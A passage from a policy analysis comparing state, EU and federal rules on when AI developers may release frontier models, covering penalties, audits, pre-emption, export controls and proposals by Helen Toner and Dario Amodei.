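A $1 million penalty gives a large company little reason to delay a major launch, or to rewrite its safety policy to avoid one. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that much in about 26 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is hundreds of millions of euros. The laws do not specify how to count violations, so a breach that continued for months might bring a larger penalty.

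Bad publicity and the prospect of a state investigation probably matter more than the penalty. Illinois's audits will increase both, because auditors must describe material deviations and developers must publish the findings. That makes a firm promise more credible to outsiders, but also riskier to break. The audits therefore benefit companies that expect to keep their promises, but give those that want flexibility another reason to promise little.

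### How the state rules compare with the EU clause

The table sets out what each text would do about a model that its developer could not show to be safe enough.

| Text | Status | Rule on release | Means of forcing a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code, Measure 4.2 | Applies to signatories | Proceed only after finding the risks acceptable | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act |
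| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Injunction |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Repealed in March 2026 | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Injunction |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a report and follow own framework | None in the act |
| RAISE Act, amended | From January 2027 | Publish a report and follow own framework | None based on risk |
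| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Publish a report and, from 2028, follow own framework | None based on risk |

The two bans were stricter than Measure 4.2 in one respect. Measure 4.2 depends on the signatory's own finding, whereas the bans depended on whether the risk was in fact unreasonable, so a developer could have broken the law even if it had sincerely judged its model acceptable.

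Measure 4.2 is stricter than either ban when test results are contradictory, because the signatory then has no favourable finding. In a lawsuit under either ban, the attorney general would normally have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, so contradictory results would have helped the developer.

Current state laws are weaker than Measure 4.2 in both situations. A developer can release a model while publicly reporting that its tests were inconclusive, provided its framework allows that. The difference may be smaller in practice for companies that have signed the Code. If a company uses one framework for both the EU and California, California's attorney general might also be able to enforce the criteria it wrote for the AI Office.

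### Federal law

Congress could override all of these state laws but had not done so as of early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The White House then urged Congress to pass a federal law that would pre-empt, or displace, them. In March 2026, Cooley judged that the California and New York laws remained in force until Congress or the courts acted. SB 53 provides that it gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

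There is also no general federal rule on when a developer must hold back a model. Latham & Watkins report that Trump signed another executive order in June 2026, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

The federal government has nonetheless stopped a release, using export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, and that AI policy researchers and industry critics saw this as emergency intervention without a clear process. Amazon had raised concerns with the Treasury secretary, who was already involved because major banks planned to use Mythos. A deployment prohibition would at least have required the government to name a legal standard and defend it in court.

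In the same article, Helen Toner, who heads CSET, described the state laws as a good first step but argued against making public release the main safety checkpoint. Companies want to launch quickly, so they are likely to rush any test required before launch, and unreleased models can also leak or be misused. Toner proposed regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. The state laws already require quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, but developers write the summaries, and no regulator can order a developer to stop using a model based on a summary.

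#### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, shortly before the export control order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the federal government should be able to block or reverse a model's deployment when outside assessments find unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

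Amodei's November proposal would also let the government block risky training. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The power to block training would fill the largest gap in the European rules, which may not cover a new model in training. Unlike Measure 4.2, it would let the government stop a developer that considered its own model safe.

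Such a power would need a standard, and the difficulty with "unreasonable risk" would be greater here. A judge reviewing a planned release can look at tests of the finished model, but an official deciding whether to block a training run would have to predict what the model will be able to do, mostly from the developer's evidence. If the official needed strong proof, they could rarely act in time, but if suspicion were enough, the government could stop a competitor's model for poor or political reasons.

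The proposal has little visible support so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Critics may also suspect that strict rules would protect Anthropic's position, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a new rival. This is a reason to examine the details, but it does not show that the power is unnecessary.

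Pre-emption could matter as much as the new power. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei said federal rules should serve mainly as a minimum, leaving states free to adopt stricter ones, and admitted that the pre-emption terms in a leaked Anthropic draft had been too broad. New York could still restore its deployment ban if Congress sets a minimum, but if Congress sets a maximum and includes no power to block a model, states would lose that option and no statute written for AI safety would replace it.
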